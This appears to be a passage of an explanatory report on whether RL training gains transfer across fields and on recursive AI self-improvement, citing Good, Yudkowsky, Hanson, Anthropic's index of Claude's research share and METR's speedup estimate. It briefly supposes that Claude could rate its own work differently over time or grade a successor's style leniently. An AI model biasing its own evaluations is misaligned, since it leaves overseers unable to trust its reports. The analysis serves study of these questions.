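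In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models and concluded that reinforcement learning makes models find solutions faster without extending what they can solve. Cheng and colleagues found that this conclusion holds on some tests but not others. The table shows results for their Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
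|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet (a puzzle the base model rarely solves) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so the fall on one and the rise on the other are two problems each. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A high Pass@1024 therefore may not mean that the base model can work out the solution. The gain on BoxNet is more substantial, and it came from training on mathematics rather than on similar puzzles.

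Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that the answer varies by task and model size. On AIME, their smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. On zebra puzzles, in which the player works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, the trained models stayed ahead at both sizes. They think models see few such puzzles in pretraining, so they have more to learn from further training. They warn, though, that Pass@N changes with the settings that control how varied a model's answers are.

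Counting solution strategies is a more direct measure. Cheng and colleagues collected responses to 240 questions from the Qwen model, 16 per question before training and 16 after, and had a language model group them by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming problem, the 16 responses used three strategies before training and one after.

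But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a route missing from the base model's sample. On another programming problem, all of the base model's sampled responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later responses used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the list. This may not be a new skill, because the base model had already used binary search on the first problem, and 16 responses are too few to show that it never did so on this one.

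For mathematics and programming, most of the evidence favours elicitation. The case for creation is stronger where the base model nearly always fails. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training found solutions the base model missed even after many attempts, especially on tasks where it initially did poorly. But training may have amplified a strategy that the base model used too rarely to appear in those attempts, which would be consistent with the strategy-selection model. If an ability appears only once in 10,000 attempts, for example, it is of little use, so whether training elicited or created it matters little to a user.

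If mathematics training mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, its benefit to other fields should come early and then stop. The results from small numbers of chat prompts fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between gains in the trained field and gains elsewhere widened as training went on and then levelled off, which fits too.

### Training in stages

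Developers often train a model on one kind of task and then another, so a later stage can undo an earlier one. Yin and colleagues tested chat and mathematics training in both orders. Adding mathematics training after chat training lowered the conversation score from 61.2 to 52.2. Mathematics followed by chat produced their best MATH500 score, 83.2, but a conversation score of only 48.8, compared with 61.2 for chat training alone. The mathematics stage seems to have made the model worse at learning conversation, which would be negative transfer. On a second conversation test, however, both orders did slightly better than chat training alone, so the loss may be specific to one test.

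Agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine to carry out tasks in many steps, can lose far more. In ACLArena (September 2026), a search score fell by about two-thirds, from 45.2 to 14.6, after the next training stage. Long tasks may magnify small losses. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60% of ten-step tasks, but at 90% accuracy per step it finishes only 35%. Agents also have to give commands in an exact format, and format is among the things that further training most easily disturbs. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics cut Qwen's tool-use score from 30.9 to 4.1 and Gemma's from 43.3 to 9.3.

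### Mixing fields and distillation

The simplest remedy is to train on several fields at once. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy on all 18,000 of their sampled problems, which covered six fields. It did about as well in each field as a copy trained on that field's 3,000 problems alone, and sometimes better, so the fields hardly interfered with one another. This doesn't show that mixing is more efficient, since the mixed copy had six times as much data.

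Yin and colleagues kept the total number of prompts fixed but replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts, using the same reward model for both. The conversation score rose from 34.3 to 54.0, and MATH500 stayed at about 79. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems. After the same number of training steps, the model was better at programming, as expected, but it also scored 46.2 instead of 33.1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics test. Code may have helped with mathematics, though this is one training run and results vary between runs.

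Training a model on many domains mostly improves its performance in those domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained two models on the full GURU collection, which covers six fields, and compared them with open models trained mainly on mathematics or science. Across 17 tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3 and the best comparison model averaged 35.4. More than a quarter of that lead came from zebra puzzles, on which it scored 39 and the comparison models scored 1 or less. On the two tests outside the six fields, it was slightly behind the best comparison model. The 32-billion-parameter model led on one of those two tests and tied on the other, but it scored 34.9 on AIME, well below the 47.5 scored by a model specialized in mathematics.

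Another remedy is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The supervised fine-tuning in these experiments was already a form of distillation. It caused the most forgetting because the student copied text it would never have written itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher rates each word, so the student gets detailed corrections but stays closer to its usual way of writing. The teacher can be an earlier copy of the same model. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that this method restored most of the instruction-following a model had lost while learning a company's internal documents, and that the model kept the new knowledge.

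A developer can also train a separate specialist model in each field and then have one student model learn from all of them, which avoids having to order the training stages. This method, called distillation, can prevent a gain in one field from causing a loss in another, but it doesn't spread the gain to other fields, because each specialist can pass on only the abilities it has.

### Larger models and longer training

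The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and most belong to the Qwen family, whose mathematics scores are unusually easy to raise. Training was also short, with each run by Yin and colleagues taking 20 to 27 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The GURU team's larger run took about 11,500, which is a lot for a university but little for a leading AI company.

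It is unclear whether transfer grows with model size. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern of transfer in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that size increased gains in the trained field more than gains in other fields. They suspect that larger models overfit, becoming too specialised in their training problems.

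The effects of longer training are also hard to extrapolate. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-weight model, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing used. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were much less reliable for programming and planning. Forecasts of transfer that can fail over such a small increase are weak evidence about systems trained with thousands of times as much computing.

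Developers also train the largest systems on so many subjects that few fields are missing from their training. A developer could train one copy with mathematics and another without it, but would still struggle to find a field that neither had been trained on.

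## Self-improvement in AI research and whether it spreads to other fields

Developers now use language models to help build the next ones. AI research differs from law or chess because a gain in it can change how later models learn every other subject. A model that gets better at designing training methods may make its successors better at law, even if the research skill itself is no use to a lawyer.

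### The argument premise by premise

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much each improvement would have to contribute to the next for this to happen.

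Good's machine does everything better than people before the explosion starts, so his argument doesn't depend on a gain spreading from one field to another. Yudkowsky thinks much less would be enough. He suggests that even a specialised programming AI with less general ability than a mouse might make significant improvements to itself. An argument that starts from such a narrow system has to explain where its breadth comes from. It needs four premises:

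1. An AI system gets better at AI research.
2. Its research produces systems that learn better.
3. Systems that learn better become more competent in many fields.
4. Some of that competence improves the next round of AI research.

The third premise is about breadth. The fourth requires less than it seems to, because AI research uses only some skills, such as programming, statistics and judging which experiment to run. A system could remain very bad at negotiation and still keep improving its successors.

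Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. For AI research, k can stand for the size of each gain relative to the one before. The table starts with a gain of 1 unit and adds up the gains over 20 rounds.

| k | Total gain in AI research | Gain in law if a tenth carries over | Gain in law if nothing carries over |
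|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 57.3 | 5.7 | 0 |

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is evidence about k, which determines whether the research gains grow. People often cite it as if it were also evidence about the share of those gains that carries over, which determines whether they reach law.

Yudkowsky expects k to be high because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits this is a great simplification. An AI could also use its gains to develop faster hardware and better algorithms for itself, which people can't do with their brains. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an example of a process that dies out. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself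 20% faster the first time it processes its own code, 3% faster the second time, and soon no faster at all. Here k is about 0.15, and the total gain is about 24%.

Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which roughly means reaching goals in many different fields without using much computing power. By that definition, an AI that got better only at writing training code would hardly have become more intelligent. Anyone who calls a research gain a gain in intelligence has therefore already assumed that it spreads to other fields. Yudkowsky warns, however, that no definition can settle what will happen.

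### Three routes from research to other fields

Gains in AI research could spread most directly within a single model. For example, a model trained to do AI research might also get better at reading contracts. Researchers have looked for this kind of far transfer after training models on mathematics and code, and the gains in other fields were mostly modest and differed between models. Training on AI research might transfer better than training on mathematics because it also involves planning and weighing messy results, but this would need to be tested separately.

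A research gain could also spread through a better learning method. Suppose an AI system invents a training algorithm that needs half as many examples in any subject. A developer can use it to train a model in law, but that model still has to learn law, because the inventor's knowledge of AI research doesn't help with contracts.

AlphaZero, a program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, shows that a learning method can be general even if nothing it learns in one task transfers to another. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned only Go, while AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It started with the rules of each game and no human games to study. By playing against itself, it trained a network to estimate which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. It beat a leading program in each game.

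The researchers used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, and learning chess did not shorten the training for Go. The chess network could not have played Go, since it took an 8-by-8 board as input and a Go board is 19 by 19.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make Good's idea seem less far-fetched. But AlphaGo Zero got better at Go, not at designing programs, and its learning algorithm didn't change. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also improve their ability to improve. People made that kind of improvement to AlphaGo Zero when they generalised its method to other games.

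The remaining route is cheaper training data. Suppose a developer has $50 million to spend, and a good set of exercises and marking guides costs $10 million per field, so it can pay for five fields. If AI systems cut the cost to $2 million, it can pay for 25. Even if each set raises scores only in its own field, the developer's next model would improve in 20 more fields than at the old price.

This needs no far transfer. The model learns law from law exercises and accounting from accounting exercises, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each ability takes separate work. To an outsider, though, the result would look just like a research gain that had spread to every field. The difference would appear in fields where nobody had paid for exercises, because the model would not improve there.

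AI systems already do much of the work in AI research. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that Epoch AI divided the work at leading AI companies into 62 tasks and gave its best guess of how much of each task AI typically does. The tasks that AI already led included generating training data and writing and reviewing code. People still chose what to work on and how to allocate computing power.

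### Whether competence is mostly accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that there is any one thing to improve. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for doing well on average at many mental tasks, which requires thousands of good parts. Brains acquired these parts through evolution, while programmers have spent decades building them into software. On this view, making a system much better at learning would require improving it at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In his nine years working in AI, Hanson never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

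Yudkowsky replies by comparing species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their architecture, so a limited change seems to have produced a very broad gain. Hanson answers that the change mattered because it let people pass on what they had learned. A person raised alone would not invent calculus, however good her brain. Both explanations fit the history, since people had better brains and accumulated culture at the same time.

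AlphaZero supports Yudkowsky's view, at least for board games. Chess programmers had spent decades writing down what makes a position good, and a general method that used none of their work beat one of the best programs built on it. But board games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice. Language models are less clear evidence for either side. One training method covers both chemistry and law, but it needs an enormous amount of text that people have already written.

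Even if Hanson is right, AI research could lead to gains in many fields by making content easier to produce. His view mainly implies that the gains would arrive field by field, after separate work in each, rather than all at once.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky leans towards thinking it could, while Hanson expects companies to sell and copy improvements. That question is separate from whether gains spread between fields, since every company could share a new programming technique that does nothing for medicine.

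### One general method or many narrow ones

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* frames the dispute as two hypotheses. If general intelligence is compact, a single method works efficiently on most real problems. If it is an ensemble, a mind combines many narrow methods and can get good at a field only by learning that field. The essay argues that research gains would compound much faster in the compact case, because improving the one method would improve performance everywhere.

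The evidence here comes mostly from the brain. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare condition leaves people able to tell faces apart but unable to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. These findings make the brain look like a collection of specialised skills. But people who are born blind use the visual part of the brain to read braille, which suggests that the same tissue can learn very different things.

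These findings are compatible if a general learning process produces specialised skills, as AlphaZero's did. Its method was compact, but what it learned in chess was no use in Go. The essay does not distinguish the method from the skills when it says that in a compact world, getting better at predicting one field would reliably help with others. Improving the method would help in every field, but using it to learn one more subject might not help with the rest.

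An ensemble could also improve quickly. The essay allows that a general mind might create narrow methods as it needs them. An AI that got much better at creating them would improve in many fields, even though each method worked in only one.

### Gains that come with losses

Yampolskiy points out that a change to a general system may improve it in one area and make it worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is better. For example, if the system's programming score rose from 60 to 80 but its contract-reading score fell from 60 to 50, a software company would switch to the new version but a law firm would not.

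A system that has to approve its own successor can check for losses only in the abilities it tests. If each new version lost 2% of its skill in some untested field, about two-thirds of the original skill would remain after 20 versions (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Losses in tool use and instruction-following after some mathematics training were much larger than 2%, and a test of mathematics alone could easily have missed them.

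Yampolskiy suggests measuring improvement with machine intelligence tests whose scores correlate strongly with a general factor. Such tests would detect a broad decline but could miss a narrow one, because gains in several abilities can hide a loss in another. A simpler remedy is to keep the old version of the system and send each task to whichever version does it better. This works for a company serving customers, but it doesn't help if the next version has to learn from a single model that has lost the skill.

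### Fields with slow feedback

A better learning method is of limited use where there is little feedback to learn from. Suppose a method needs 10,000 graded attempts to reach a useful standard. A programming model can make and test that many in an hour. A model that drafts contracts may have to wait for disputes to show which clauses were bad, and if a company sees 100 informative disputes a year, that will take 100 years. If an AI researcher then invents a method that needs only a tenth as many attempts, the programming model will need six minutes, but the contract model will still need ten years.

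One reply is that law already has a lot of feedback, because court judgments record centuries of disputes and a model can learn from them without waiting for new ones. Developers can also train a reward model on lawyers' choices between drafts, as they do for conversation. Both methods reduce the shortage of feedback, but lawyers can be wrong about which clause will hold up in ten years, and a model trained on their choices would learn their mistakes.

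Slow feedback also affects AI research. A program can check in seconds whether training code runs, but it may take a large training run to show whether a research direction was worth a year's computing power. This may be one reason people still make most of the decisions about what to work on. If so, slow feedback limits k as well as the share of each gain that reaches other fields.

### Claude's share of the research at Anthropic

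In September 2026 Anthropic published an index measuring how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) explains that AI "leads" at level 4, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

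According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

Self-rating is an obvious weakness. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, and according to Globaia they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched only 35% of the time. The ratings therefore look fairly consistent, but the comparison also suggests that people disagree about what the levels mean. Small disagreements can't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, though it could be explained if Claude applied different standards to the earlier months than to August.

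Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how long the work takes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, 100 days of work would take 74, making research about 1.35 times as fast. If checking Claude's work took people as long as doing it themselves, research would be no faster.

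The index provides no evidence that improvement spreads to other fields, because all 378 categories are parts of AI research and development. Claude could lead in every category and still be no better at contracts than it was in February.

### Whether progress has sped up

Companies have also asked their own researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic cited one such survey in its February risk report, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted from its own earlier research that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

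In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But in November, after three months of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary of their report, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

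Part of the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as many (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Adding other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR thinks the lower ratio could be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind its competitors in 2025 and was partly catching up.

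METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers rather than by working alone. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. These judgements are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubled pace of progress could come from a one-time jump, perhaps because of a single large training run, or from feedback, in which each gain speeds up the next. Suppose the pace is twice the old rate in the first quarter of a year. After a one-time jump, it stays there, and the year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. With strong feedback, it might rise to 3, 5 and then 8 times the old rate in the next three quarters, and the year would bring four and a half years' worth. The two cases look the same at the end of the first quarter, and METR's data don't yet distinguish them, so the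 data provide only weak evidence about k.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used METR's estimate in its model of AI progress. All six authors now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of an AI company's coding and match its best researchers' judgement about what to investigate. But they give only a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, an AI will match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. To get from the research milestone to the broader one, gains must spread to many fields, and the forecasters assumed how that happens rather than measuring it.

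METR's result comes closer to showing broad improvement than Anthropic's index of Claude's work does, because the benchmarks METR used cover more than AI research. But the result applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may lag behind. A combined score also can't show whether AI got better at mathematics because research methods improved or because Anthropic used AI to write more mathematics problems.

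### Reproducing old results and producing new ones

Tests of complete research projects give a better idea of what AI systems can do without help. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

Producing new results is a harder test. Suppose a company gives AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and asks the papers' authors to judge what the agents find. The agents do all the engineering, but the authors reject both results.

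Two papers would be far too few to estimate how often AI research succeeds, and the authors might be harsh judges because they have already answered the same questions in their own way. Even if they accepted both results, success at AI research would not be evidence of a gain in any other field.

### Measuring gains outside AI research

To find out whether a gain in AI research has spread to other fields, a developer would have to test models in those fields and control what the models had learned about them. The right comparison depends on how the gain would spread.

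| Route | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer within one model | Train one copy on AI research and another for just as long on other material, with no law in either | The first copy reads contracts better |
| Better learning method | Train two copies on the same law data, one with the old method and one with the new | The new method needs fewer examples to reach the same score |
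| Cheaper training data | Keep the method fixed and add AI-made exercises in some fields but not others | Only the fields with new exercises improve |

A gain in law alone would not show that the improvement is broad. Suppose the old method needs 8,000 marked contracts to reach a score of 70 and the new one needs 4,000, or 50% fewer. The developer could repeat the comparison in tax, nursing notes, negotiation and several other fields, chosen after the method was final so that nobody could tune it to them. Reductions of around 50% in most of these fields would be good evidence of learning to learn. If the new method needed 50% fewer examples in programming but about as many as the old one elsewhere, the improvement would be narrow, however much it sped up AI research.

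Experts, rather than a Claude model, would have to mark the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, since a Claude model might give higher marks to its successor's style. The developer would also need to record whether people or AI systems found the new method. If people found it, the result would be evidence that better methods spread to other fields, but not that AI systems doing AI research produce them.

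Outsiders can't run these comparisons on the leading systems because they can't train copies of them. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, objects that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. Anthropic has since promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators could ask the company to train the two copies on tax or nursing notes as well as on code.
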